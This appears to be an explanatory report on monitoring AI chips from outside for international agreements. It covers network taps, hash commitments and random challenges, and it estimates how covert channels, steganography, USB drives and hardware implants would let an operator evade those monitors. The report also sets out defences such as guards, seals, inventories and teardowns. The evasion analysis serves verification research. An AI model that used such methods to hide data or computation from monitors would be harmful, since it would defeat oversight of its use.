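# Side channels and smuggled data as limits on monitoring AI chips from outside

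## What do instruments around AI chips measure, and why does a hidden data route defeat them?

Monitoring AI chips from outside is a proposed way to check how a company or state uses its AI hardware. The proposals come from AI verification, a young research field that takes part of its framework from nuclear arms control. In all of them, an operator owns and runs the chips and makes claims about their use (the technical papers call it the prover). A verifier, which does not trust the operator, places instruments around the chips, such as devices that copy the traffic on network cables or meters that record electric power, and compares the readings with the operator's account of what the chips computed. In the hardest case, the two are rival states with capable intelligence services.

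An instrument on a cable records only what passes through that cable. If the operator can move data in and out another way, such as on a USB drive in a technician's pocket or by radio, the readings can show no violation while the chips do forbidden work.

### How the chips are connected

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors specialised for AI computation, such as the graphics processors Nvidia sells to data centres. A server holds several accelerators, a rack holds several servers, and a pod is a group of racks wired closely enough to work as one unit. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) survey of hidden data routes, uses an example pod of eight Nvidia racks with 72 accelerators each. Large sites have many pods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*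 (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design intended for sites with 100,000 accelerators or more.

Backend links carry "east-west" traffic, which moves among the accelerators and between them and storage. Much of it consists of tensors, the large arrays of numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer. The frontend link carries "north-south" traffic, which consists of requests, answers and files moving between the accelerators and the outside world.

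The frontend network carries far less data than the links between accelerators or servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, reports that links between individual accelerators run at terabytes per second and links between servers at about 100 gigabytes per second. MIRI estimates that a pod answering customers needs only single-digit gigabits per second on the frontend, apart from occasional file transfers, even if each accelerator produces thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. A device that stored everything from a 100-gigabyte-per-second link would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Frontend traffic would take far less storage, and it is mostly text and files, which an inspector can understand more readily than an isolated tensor.

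### What a verifier would check

An agreement on AI could restrict training, the long computation that produces a model, or inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. MIRI gives four examples of claims that a verifier might want to test:

- Only approved models answer requests.
- Nobody carries out an unreported training run on the site.
- Nobody puts the approved models to banned uses, such as domestic mass surveillance.
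- Safety evaluations test the model that the operator names, and not a decoy.

Baker and colleagues describe the verifier's job more abstractly. The operator declares what its large clusters did. The verifier then has to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no secret data centres exist. Hidden data routes chiefly threaten the check for undeclared work in known data centres. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for months, so the verifier does not have to catch a small illicit program.

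No international agreement in force in late 2026 requires anyone to accept such checks; the designs are preparation for one that may come. In *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of over 100 verification researchers and engineers, FAR.AI (2026) notes that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly said that a collective slowdown of AI development would be preferable, while competition makes it unattractive for any one developer or country to slow down alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether states can agree on such a slowdown or anything similar may depend on whether they can check compliance.

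### Six layers, and the case for staying outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle do the whole job, so that several together would give redundancy.

One layer of monitoring lies inside the accelerator, where a chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, which could sign a log of every job. This gives the most direct view of the computation, but the verifier must trust a very complicated chip that may come from a hostile supply chain and sits in the operator's own building. Such security features have had many flaws. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified security component, on a laptop in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own equivalent technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Engineers often cannot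 repair a flaw in silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by the paper's arithmetic.

Two layers use separate devices outside the chip. Network taps copy or intercept traffic on cables. Analog sensors measure physical quantities, mainly electric power, and the verifier uses these measurements to estimate how much computing took place.

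The remaining three layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They need little new technology, and many people work on a large model (OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credits 287 contributors). But a determined violator would confine the secret to a few vetted people, and Baker and colleagues leave open how effective the three layers would be.

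Outside devices are attractive because they can monitor an accelerator without access to its internals. Technicians could fit them to existing hardware. Their makers could use separate supply chains and optimise for security, with no pressure to compete on speed. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya argues that a tap can be simple enough to inspect physically, provided that it only collects evidence and leaves the difficult analysis to other machines. FAR.AI judges outside measurement "likely to be more robust" against some kinds of manipulation than attestations from a chip in an adversary's data centre.

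These are judgements about designs, not test results. Outside devices also have drawbacks. The verifier has to infer what a chip did from its inputs and outputs or its power draw, which leaves margins of error large enough to hide a modest amount of computing. Tapping every chip-to-chip connection would require redesigning proprietary hardware. Even with a full record of the traffic between accelerators, Baker and colleagues call proving that the cluster ran only the declared code "an unsolved problem". They expect that an operator could circumvent both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress.

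### One request, from the tap to the challenge

Several of the newer designs therefore concentrate on the frontend. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, traces a single inference request through such a system. With the tap in the position that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues suggest for it, the recording goes like this:

1. A customer's prompt arrives at the data centre in encrypted form. A gateway removes the encryption used on the public internet and passes the prompt on towards a pod, over a link with a network tap.
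2. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets. A hash is a short string of fixed length calculated from the data; a change to a single character gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same one. The prompt goes by in a mixed stream, along with file loads, maintenance sessions and other customers' requests, and the tap makes no attempt to sort them.
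3. The model generates its answer token by token. The answer leaves over the same link, and the tap hashes that as well.
4. Only the hashes go to the verifier. They travel through an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the operator receives exactly what the verifier receives, and both parties store them. Each hash now serves as a commitment: it fixes what the traffic said without revealing it.
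5. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or the means to regenerate it bit for bit, and writes a manifest that assigns the hashes to particular requests and files.

Nothing further happens until the verifier issues a challenge, possibly much later, by picking some of the stored hashes at random. The operator must then feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own facility. Those computers check that the data produce the committed hashes. They then run the declared model again on the same prompt to see whether it produces the recorded answer, a step called replay, and screen the result for rule violations. They output a verdict without releasing the customer's text.

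The operator fails the challenge outright if the data are missing or do not match the hash. If replay gives a different result, either the operator's declaration was false or something in the set-up malfunctioned, and investigators have to find out which.

Checking records at random keeps the workload manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and checking a false record always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one in *k* random challenges is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate that this chance is about 96 per cent for *p* = 0.1 per cent and *k* = 3,200. The formula does not depend on the total volume of traffic, so a giant data centre needs no more challenges than a small one.

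The formula applies only to messages that were recorded. A message that bypassed the tap has no hash, so no number of challenges will select it.

### The assumption that nothing goes around

A hidden data route matters more because a frontend tap does not record the computation itself. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues write that their device prevents the results of a secret workload from getting out, but does not directly prevent the workload. The argument is that an operator has little use for a computation if it can never collect the output. This works only if the results have no other way out.

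Take an operator that serves declared customers with most of a pod and gives the spare capacity to an undeclared model. Instructions for that model go in by a hidden route, and its answers come out the same way. Meanwhile the tap hashes the customers' traffic and the operator stores it faithfully. Every challenge then succeeds, because every record is true. (Power sensors might still register the extra work.)

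A hidden route can also connect one pod to another, letting the operator combine units that the verifier believes are separate. MIRI describes the tradeoff this creates in where to draw the monitored boundary. If the verifier draws it around each rack, only small groups of accelerators can exchange data unobserved, but the verifier has to equip and guard many more boundaries than it would around whole pods.

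Most of the designers state the assumption without examining it further. Cankaya lists as a premise of the trace that the operator can communicate with a monitored pod only over the tapped link. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues assume physical monitoring of the facility and treat how to achieve it as out of scope. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) also starts with isolated machines whose entire traffic passes through the verifier's device. Baker and colleagues do include the problem among the working steps of their protocol, which requires "verifying limits on significant data exchanges via side-channels". They add that inspections, cameras, barriers and sensors may help, but don't elaborate.

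According to MIRI's survey, taps must intercept "all or almost all communication" with the accelerators. The survey is based on a three-week study of published work, and MIRI expects that parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and have experts attack it before relying on any such defence.

### Side channels, covert channels and steganography

A side channel is a physical effect that carries information by a route not meant for communication. In the classic example, from 1985, the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that an antenna outside a building could pick up a computer monitor's stray radio emission well enough to reconstruct the picture on the screen. With monitored AI chips, the owner is the sender rather than the victim, which makes the verifier's task harder than this example suggests. The owner can shape the signal and choose where to put the receiver, while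 an eavesdropper has to work with whatever the machine happens to emit.

Covert channel is the broader term for any hidden route that someone deliberately uses to pass data, such as a side channel or a USB drive.

Steganography needs no separate route, since it hides a message inside data that look ordinary. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues give the example of a text in which the second character of every word spells out something else. A message can also be hidden in network traffic, for example in the padding bytes that fill up short packets. The tap hashes the hidden message with the rest of the data, so the verifier holds a commitment to it without knowing that it exists. Replay may expose the message if the declared computation would have produced different data. If the message is hidden somewhere that replay does not reproduce, such as a packet header, the traffic has to be cleaned in transit,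 and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a gateway to do this.

Hidden data routes also worry the operator, because the verifier's instruments sit in a building full of trade secrets and possibly state secrets, and a dishonest verifier could use the instruments to spy. To limit smuggling by the operator, Cankaya considers it enough to keep the covert bandwidth (the number of bits per second that hidden routes can carry) too low for undeclared work to be feasible. Cankaya allows practically no leakage to the verifier, because the sealed computers that answer challenges handle model weights and customer data under the control of the verifier's own programmable devices, and even a few leaked bits could do damage there. The room that holds these computers may be as small as three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a data centre.

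### An adversary who must not be caught

Ordinary computer security favours the attacker, because the defender has to close every gap and a single breach is enough to lose the secret. Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma. By that standard, monitoring an entire data centre against a hostile state looks close to hopeless.

MIRI and Cankaya both argue that zero leakage is the wrong standard. They rely on a model from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, the covert adversary, who cheats only if it expects not to be caught. An operator that has signed an agreement fits this description fairly well, because it has let inspectors in and wants to keep looking compliant. Such an operator fails if it is caught even once, so it has to avoid detection every time it uses the hidden route. The verifier can miss some of those uses and keep adding cheap, imperfect layers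 of monitoring until the risk of being caught outweighs the gain from cheating. Under this model, the verifier also doesn't have to stop all leakage, only make it too slow to be useful.

Cankaya concedes that the operator can build a replica of the monitoring system, practise on it in secret, and then use only the attacks that have worked reliably. Cankaya replies that each attempt must still get through all the layers of the real system at once. That seems right where the layers are independent and each has some chance of detecting the attack, but the argument doesn't apply to a route that no instrument covers. A network tap cannot detect a USB drive, however often someone carries it past, so any risk of being caught must come from the guards, the searches and the other sensors in the building.

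## How much smuggled data would matter?

A hidden route is useful to an operator only if it can move the data in reasonable time. The transfer time is the size of the data divided by the covert bandwidth, so a rate too slow for copying a model may be fast enough for copying its answers. MIRI argues that a verifier can tolerate single-digit kilobits per second in and out of a rack or pod. It calls a hidden route at such rates "useless" for ordinary training across pods and "borderline useless" for secretly running a model spread over several. Defences that accept this much leakage would be far cheaper than defences that try to stop every bit.

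### Moving a whole model

MIRI gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each. Sending those 560 billion bits at 5 kilobits per second would take about three and a half years. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could hide 40 megabits per second in the model answers leaving a site with 200,000 accelerators. At that rate, even a 1-terabyte model would take under three days to send.

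The operator already has copies of its approved models, so the transfers that matter are bringing an undeclared model in or taking a secretly trained one out. For a large model, a rate of 5 kilobits per second is a serious obstacle to both. The real rate would probably be lower, because MIRI's figure is a physical upper limit that real equipment doesn't quite reach. A small model would take much less time. One with seven billion parameters would take about 130 days at one byte per parameter, or about 65 days at half a byte.

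The allowance also adds up across a site. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators has about 174 pods of 576. If each pod leaked a different slice of the 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kilobits per second, the whole model would leave the site in about a week. Using every pod would give the verifier 174 places to catch the operator, which is a real deterrent. Still, the allowance is safe for large models only if the total leak is also limited to a few kilobits per second at the building's outer boundary.

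### Splitting a training run across pods

In ordinary synchronous training, each group of machines computes a gradient, a proposed correction to every parameter, and all the groups average their gradients after every step. For 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one gradient is 1.1 trillion bits. Sending it once at 5 kilobits per second would take seven years, and a training run has many thousands of steps. This strongly supports MIRI's description of such a slow channel as "useless".

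But developers no longer have to train this way. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps, then send only the net change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, and each continues from the result. MIRI concedes that an operator could train across pods at far lower bandwidth with a moderate loss of efficiency, but doesn't say how low.

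The best evidence from a real run comes from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. The model scored roughly as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. The sites computed for 20 minutes (30 steps) between exchanges of updates, and each exchange took an average of 70 seconds.

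They could do this because they compressed the updates more than 146-fold. From each block of 4,096 values, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It kept a record of what it had left out and added that to the next update. On average this comes to 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32, or about 16 gigabits for one update of the whole model. (At the upload limit of 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues give, 16 gigabits would take about 145 seconds, which is hard to square with the 70 they report. The size itself follows from their settings.)

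At 5 kilobits per second, one such update takes 37 days. A site working at the same pace would complete nearly 80,000 steps in that time. The real run was already in its late stages at step 110,000, so a run of similar length would allow only one or two exchanges. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which tested the same compression method, reports good results with 15 to 100 steps between exchanges. At 40 megabits per second, the update takes under seven minutes, and sending one every 20 minutes needs about 13 megabits per second. A pod of 576 accelerators would finish 30 steps much sooner than eight accelerators did, so it would need a faster link, larger training batches or longer gaps between exchanges.

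A simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) points to a similar range. It models a developer evading a treaty by training on many small, unregistered sites, each no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators. For a training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations, the size at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, the hardware would cost about $31 million if each site had a connection of 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. Rahman gives no estimate for lower rates.

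Those compute penalties don't carry over directly to pods, which are much larger and have far more memory. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) used Rahman's simulator and found that splitting a run adds much to the computing required only when there are many sites with little memory and bandwidth. Splitting a run across a few large pods would therefore probably add less computing than splitting it across Rahman's small sites. Rahman also warns that the simulator extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model.

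Google's version of the method needs more bandwidth. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions at about the speed of a single site. In one simulated setting, keeping the accelerators busy 90 per cent of the time took 104 gigabits per second with ordinary training, 1.7 with their method, and 0.43 when they also cut each value in the updates to 4 bits.

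How much further compression can go is unclear. When Douillard and colleagues cut the values to 2 bits, the model's prediction error rose by 32 per cent, but *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff* reports no loss at 2 bits, probably because its method carries forward whatever it leaves out. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre with small models and could narrow the requirement only to between 1 and 5 bits per value. Reddy also found that when sites missed 20 per cent of the exchanges early in the training of a small language model, the error rose by about 2 per cent. A verifier who only interrupts a hidden link from time to time would therefore hardly slow the training.

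These results lower the bandwidth needed for split training from many gigabits per second to about ten megabits per second per pod, for a model of about 70 billion parameters. Single-digit kilobits per second would still be more than a thousand times too slow, so this part of MIRI's claim still holds. But the margin depends on algorithms, which are improving quickly. Rahman's simulator originally assumed 16-fold compression, and Rahman raised that to 150-fold after the Covenant-72B result.

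A patient operator might not need to connect pods. Rahman lists Nvidia's 72-accelerator GB200 rack at 162 quadrillion operations per second. Eight such racks, running at an assumed 40 per cent of that speed, would complete 10^25 operations in between seven and eight months. Limiting traffic between pods would not affect a training run that fits inside one, so the verifier would have to notice the missing computing power or stop the finished model from leaving.

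### Using a model that is already inside

Splitting a model across two pods would also be far too slow at 5 kilobits per second, but the operator has no reason to do it. In a model as wide as Covenant-72B, 8,192 intermediate numbers pass from one layer to the next for each token, and at 16 bits each they would take 26 seconds to cross between pods. MIRI itself says that one modern rack-scale server has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest models, so the model can stay where it is and only prompts and answers have to cross the boundary.

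Text takes up much less data by comparison. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes about 17 bits, so 5 kilobits per second carries roughly 290 tokens a second, or 25 million a day. At three-quarters of an English word per token, a common rule of thumb, that is about 19 million words a day.

Compression would let the same hidden route carry more text. If the sender and receiver run the same language model, the sender only has to transmit what the model fails to predict. Cankaya cites a perplexity of about 6.5 for Meta's Llama 2 13B, which means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as picking from 6.5 equally likely options. That works out to 2.7 bits per token, so the route could carry about 1,850 tokens a second.

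Cankaya and colleagues assume that an accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second, so even without compression the route could carry about a seventh of one accelerator's output. That rules out a secret chatbot for millions of customers but not secret research, because a model working on a hard problem writes a great deal of reasoning that nobody outside needs to see. A whole pod could write over a million tokens a second, and the operator would have to get out only the one in 4,000 that matters. A ten-page summary of 7,000 tokens takes 24 seconds to send at 5 kilobits per second. At 100 bits per second it still takes only 20 minutes, so restricting the channel further would not help much.

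Cankaya and colleagues see the main remaining risk as this combination of hidden computation and small leaks of results, rather than bulk theft. Cankaya, who also wrote MIRI's survey, calls the secret use of approved models for banned purposes the most challenging violation to defend against. The same working draft lists which hidden uses are possible at which bandwidths as an open question. Until someone answers it, "tolerable" is a judgement about which violations matter, and the transfer times support that judgement only for violations that require moving a lot of data.

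### What the other defences add

MIRI's argument relies on more than limited bandwidth. Its claim about running models holds especially if the verifier adds other defences, such as periodic memory wipes, which overwrite everything the machines have stored. The operator also has to get a transmitter past inspectors and keep its signal below what the verifier's sensors can detect. The few kilobits per second might remain physically possible despite these obstacles, but using them would still carry a risk.

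Wiping works well against an undeclared model. A hidden channel of 5 kilobits per second delivers at most 378 megabytes in a week, so an operator could never finish smuggling a 70-gigabyte model back in between weekly wipes. Wiping doesn't keep out an approved model for long, because the operator may openly reload it over the tapped link after every wipe.

Small additions to an approved model could also be smuggled back in after a wipe. Fine-tuning methods such as LoRA store a change in a model's behaviour in a separate file much smaller than the model. A file of 100 million parameters at one byte each would take 44 hours to smuggle in again, leaving five days of use in every week. For approved models, the reply therefore depends mostly on instruments that could detect the hidden work, for instance by accounting for computing time. Limits on the links between chips would do more against secret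 training.

### Data going in and data going out

The limit on smuggled data can differ between incoming and outgoing traffic. Cankaya and colleagues try to close the hidden routes in outgoing traffic but do not restrict messages hidden in incoming prompts, because customers may write anything. An operator could therefore send instructions in through the monitored link and need a separate route only for the answers.

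A slow hidden route suits tasks that read a lot and report little. Suppose an operator uses an approved model for mass surveillance and wants a yes-or-no verdict on each intercepted message. Each verdict is one bit, so a hidden route of 5 kilobits per second can carry 5,000 verdicts a second, or 432 million a day. At 100 tokens per message, the incoming text needs 8.5 megabits per second, which is far too much for the hidden route but less than 1 per cent of the capacity of a one-gigabit-per-second frontend link.

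Training requires moving more data both in and out. Unless suitable text is already on the site or arrives in permitted traffic, a secret run on as much text as Covenant-72B used would have to bring in about 19 trillion bits, which would take 119 years at 5 kilobits per second. In a split run, each pod must also receive the other pods' updates and send its own. The 40 megabits per second from hidden messages in model answers would help little, because that is the total for the whole site. Each pod would get about 115 kilobits per second, and at that rate one compressed update takes 38 hours.

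The times below assume a steady, error-free rate and text at 17 bits per token. For training split across pods, the rate is per pod.

| Violation | Data that must cross | Size | At 100 bit/s | At 5 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 40 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret research with an approved model | Ten-page result, out | 119 kilobits | 20 minutes | 24 seconds | under 1 second | under 1 second |
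| Regular secret use of an approved model | 25 million tokens of answers, out | 425 megabits | 49 days | 1 day | 7 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Changing an approved model's behaviour | Add-on of 100 million parameters, in | 800 megabits | 93 days | 44 hours | 13 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Low-communication training across pods | One compressed update of a 72-billion-parameter model, in and out | 16 gigabits | 5 years | 37 days | 4.4 hours | under 7 minutes |
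| Running or removing an undeclared model | 70 billion parameters at one byte each, in or out | 560 gigabits | 177 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 days | 3.9 hours |
| Synchronous training across pods | One uncompressed gradient for 70 billion parameters, in and out at every step | 1.1 terabits | 355 years | 7 years | 13 days | 7.8 hours |
| Running or removing a very large undeclared model | 1 terabyte of parameters, in or out | 8 terabits | 2,500 years | 51 years | 93 days | 2.3 days |
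| Secret training inside one pod | 1.1 trillion tokens of text, in | 19 terabits | 5,900 years | 119 years | 7 months | 5.4 days |

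## What can be smuggled on USB drives and hidden hardware?

Carrying an 8-terabyte drive out of a data centre once a day moves an average of about 740 megabits per second (64 trillion bits a day). That is nearly 150,000 times the 5 kilobits per second in MIRI's example, and far more than most routes based on radio, sound or electric current can carry.

At this rate, an operator avoids most of the obstacles of a slow channel. The drive could hold eight copies of a 1-terabyte model. The text for a secret training run as large as Covenant-72B's would fill less than a third of the drive. An operator could bring the text in on one trip, train the model inside a single pod, and take it out on a second trip.

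The drawback is delay, because data moves only when someone carries it. A day's wait matters little for secret research, but it rules out a secret chat service. Hand-carrying data is also poorly suited to training split across pods, because a technician who carried updates between them every 20 minutes would attract attention. With one exchange a day, sites working at Covenant-72B's pace would complete over 2,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the intervals that have worked well.

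### The openings on an AI server

In recent Nvidia rack designs, 18 flat servers called compute trays slide into each rack, and each tray holds four accelerators. Manufacturers publish the layout of these trays. Lenovo's *Compute tray front view* and Lenovo's *Technical specifications* cover a tray with B300 accelerators. NVIDIA (2025) documents the slightly older DGX GB200 in a user guide, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* covers the newer Vera Rubin generation. Between them they show five kinds of opening:

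- Drive bays. The Lenovo tray has eight at the front, for solid-state drives of up to 4 terabytes each, and technicians can swap these drives while the server runs. Two of them would hold the 8 terabytes of the example. The DGX GB200 tray has four data drives of 3.84 terabytes and a smaller boot drive; the GIGABYTE tray has five bays.
- USB ports. Lenovo puts a USB 3.0 port on every tray and a USB 2.0 port on the rack's management switch. On the GIGABYTE tray, a single USB-C port serves for both data and a monitor.
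- Serial ports, which give technicians a text console for debugging. The ones on the GB200's switch trays run at 115,200 baud by default, or about 92 kilobits of data per second. Even this old-fashioned connection is some 18 times faster than MIRI's 5 kilobits per second.
- Management sockets. These lead to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which staff can restart or repair a server remotely. On another Nvidia system, the DGX B300, NVIDIA lists remote storage among its functions.
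- Spare network sockets. The GB200 guide marks a one-gigabit Ethernet socket on each compute tray as "Not Connected". An eight-rack pod has 144 of them, and a cable in any one could carry more than the daily drive.

A tap on the frontend link doesn't monitor traffic through any of these openings unless the installers route that traffic through the tap. The management network, for instance, needs its own tap or must end inside the pod.

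Drive bays are probably more useful to a smuggler than USB ports. Copying 8 terabytes over USB 3.0, at its nominal 5 gigabits per second, takes over three and a half hours, and a foreign device has to stay attached to the server the whole time. A drive in a bay looks normal and can be removed quickly. NVIDIA intends these drives for copies of training data and for temporary checkpoints (the saved states of a model in training), so they fill up with valuable material in ordinary use.

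Replacing hardware is also routine. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* has chapters on replacing data drives, boot drives, network cards and the module that holds the management controller. A site with 100,000 accelerators in GB200 trays would have 25,000 trays and 125,000 drives. If 1% of the drives failed each year, staff would replace three or four a day, and the daily drive in the example could leave with the broken ones. An inspector might be unable to read the drives, because the DGX B300's data drives encrypt themselves, and the operator would object to the attempt anyway. A rule that all storage must be shredded before it leaves the site, with both sides watching, looks more workable.

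### What states have carried across air gaps

A monitored pod would be air-gapped, meaning separated from outside networks, except for its tapped links. Spies have crossed air gaps for many years, and published cases give some idea of which routes they prefer.

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware that had appeared over 15 years and were built to attack air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to move data in and out. SecurityWeek reports that they all targeted Windows computers and that analysts have, with high confidence, attributed some of them to states.

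Stuxnet is the best-known early case. In 2010, Siemens-made equipment at an Iranian nuclear site began to malfunction. According to the Center for Internet Security's article *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying*, a visiting team from Belarus found evidence that someone had physically planted the malware there.

Later cases took time to become public. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes an espionage group that attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and at a government body in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET found unfamiliar tools in May 2022, linked them to the group because they resembled a tool already published, and only then identified the earlier embassy attack. It does not name a state behind the group. In the most recent case, described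 in Park's *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (2026), the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 that a group backed by North Korea was using removable drives to pass commands to isolated computers and bring data back.

These cases are good evidence that USB drives work in practice, but weaker evidence about AI data centres. The spies had to get their software past the computers' owners, and relied on employees who didn't know what they were carrying. An AI operator owns the servers and employs the courier, so it needs no malware. Its courier would instead have to get past guards at the door, and most of these victims had nothing close to the guards a treaty would require. Detection would also differ, because security companies found these campaigns by analysing malicious software, and a verifier who stays outside the chips has no software on the operator's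 servers to do that.

States have also put hidden hardware, known as implants, into other people's equipment. In December 2013, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported on a 50-page catalogue of such tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to SecurityWeek, the catalogue covered products from makers including Cisco, Dell, Juniper, Hewlett-Packard and Huawei. One entry, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *COTTONMOUTH-I*, describes a USB implant that bridges an air gap by radio. Another entry, NSA (2013), describes an implant called IRONCHEF, which the agency installed by intercepting computers. If somebody removed the spying software that came with it, the agency could use the implant to find out why and reinstall the software. This matters to a verifier who relies on wiping memory, because a wipe doesn't remove hardware.

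An internal NSA newsletter from June 2010 describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, installed implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on to the targets, according to Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014). The public learned of both practices from leaked documents, not from a customer finding an implant. Allegations of implants in server motherboards are less solid; the companies concerned denied them, as *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) notes.

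### Guards, sealed ports and inventories

The first defence is to control who enters the data centre and what they carry. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves and of the devices they handle inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes portals that both sides monitor, modelled on the START nuclear arms treaty, and considers them achievable in under two years. It says existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides can use them.

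That judgement concerns the theft of AI chips, which are much easier to spot than storage. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Finding one on a person takes a search that few technicians would accept twice a day, so escorts who watch them work at the rack may be more useful than searches at the door. MIRI suggests multinational guards and inspection teams whose members watch each other. The guards would have to be paid around the clock, and they are a risk to the operator because they work close to its secrets.

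Guards are more likely to discover smuggling when it is repeated. If they find a hidden drive on one trip in twenty, an operator who sends one out every day for a month has a 79 per cent chance of being discovered. But an operator can take out a finished model in one trip, with a 5 per cent chance of discovery. The covert-adversary argument relies on the operator having to escape detection repeatedly, so it is weakest for hidden drives, the route with the greatest capacity.

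ESET calls the physical removal or disabling of USB ports "the ultimate protection" for an isolated network, but accepts that some organisations can't do without them and says these should keep only the ports they need. On AI servers, the ports would have to be physically removed or disabled. Switching them off in software protects an owner against intruders, but here the suspect is the owner, who can switch them on again.

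Blocked ports make repairs harder. A technician who needs the serial console to revive a crashed server has to break a seal, and someone from the verifier's side has to watch and apply a new one. Cankaya considers seals a helpful layer but doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee them against a highly capable state, so guards are still needed. Sealing also leaves open the drive bays and network sockets that the server needs to work.

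The checks also have to cover neighbouring equipment. A verifier who fills every USB port on the compute trays but misses the one on the management switch has gained very little. Baker and colleagues make the general point that a violator who wants to avoid detection will target the part of a verification scheme least likely to catch it, so that part sets the chance of detection for the whole scheme.

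Inspectors can check hardware against a declared inventory, in which the operator lists every drive, card and cable by type and serial number. Anything not on the list is automatically a violation. An inventory is cheap, and it matters most for the periodic memory wipes that MIRI recommends. A slow hidden channel could never restore a 70-gigabyte model between weekly wipes, but an undeclared drive on a USB 3.0 port could reload it in about two minutes. MIRI gives undeclared hard drives as its example of what inspectors can catch by opening a server.

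An inventory won't catch a part that looks like what its label says but contains something else, such as a drive labeled 4 terabytes that holds 8. A verifier can find some hidden capacity by filling a machine's memory with the verifier's own data, but only if the test can access that capacity.

### Looking inside the machines

MIRI ranks inspections by how much they disrupt the operator. The least disruptive is an external inspection, with measuring devices if necessary. It is quick enough to cover most of a site's pods and would catch an unexpected cable or a drive in a bay that should be empty, but it would miss anything inside a closed case.

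Inspectors must shut a server down to open it, but they can then find any ordinary component that goes beyond the agreed specification. They would probably miss a device hidden inside a legitimate part, such as a memory chip moulded into a connector or a board layer not visible from above.

X-rays reach some of those places. The inspector compares the image with that of a part known to be good. Electronics buyers already do this to detect counterfeits, and MIRI notes that the SL5 Standard, a set of security requirements for AI, also calls for X-ray examination. The method depends on a trustworthy reference part. In the worst case that Cankaya considers, the operator is a government working with all of its domestic companies. If the manufacturer is one of them, the reference part may contain the same implant, in which case the two images will match. MIRI adds that comparison is easier for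 standard, portable parts than for the structure of a building, so inspectors need different methods to find a device in the floor under a rack.

In a destructive teardown, a laboratory takes the hardware apart permanently. If inspectors may carry it away, they have practically unlimited time to examine it. MIRI is unsure whether teardowns favour the inspector or the attacker, and offers only the intuition that a capable agency would change the attacker's calculation a great deal. Cankaya mentions an attack that would defeat most laboratories, in which researchers altered the chemical doping of a chip's silicon without adding or moving any circuits. Even an electron microscope can hardly detect this, but such a change can't store a model. Smuggling a lot of data requires extra memory or a transmitter, and both take up space, so a laboratory can find them.

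A teardown that destroys ten racks costs $40 million, at the $4 million per rack that MIRI assumes. Inspectors can save money by choosing cheap components that make good hiding places, such as power supplies or cable assemblies. Taking drives to a foreign laboratory is also difficult, because the parts that most need checking may contain the operator's models.

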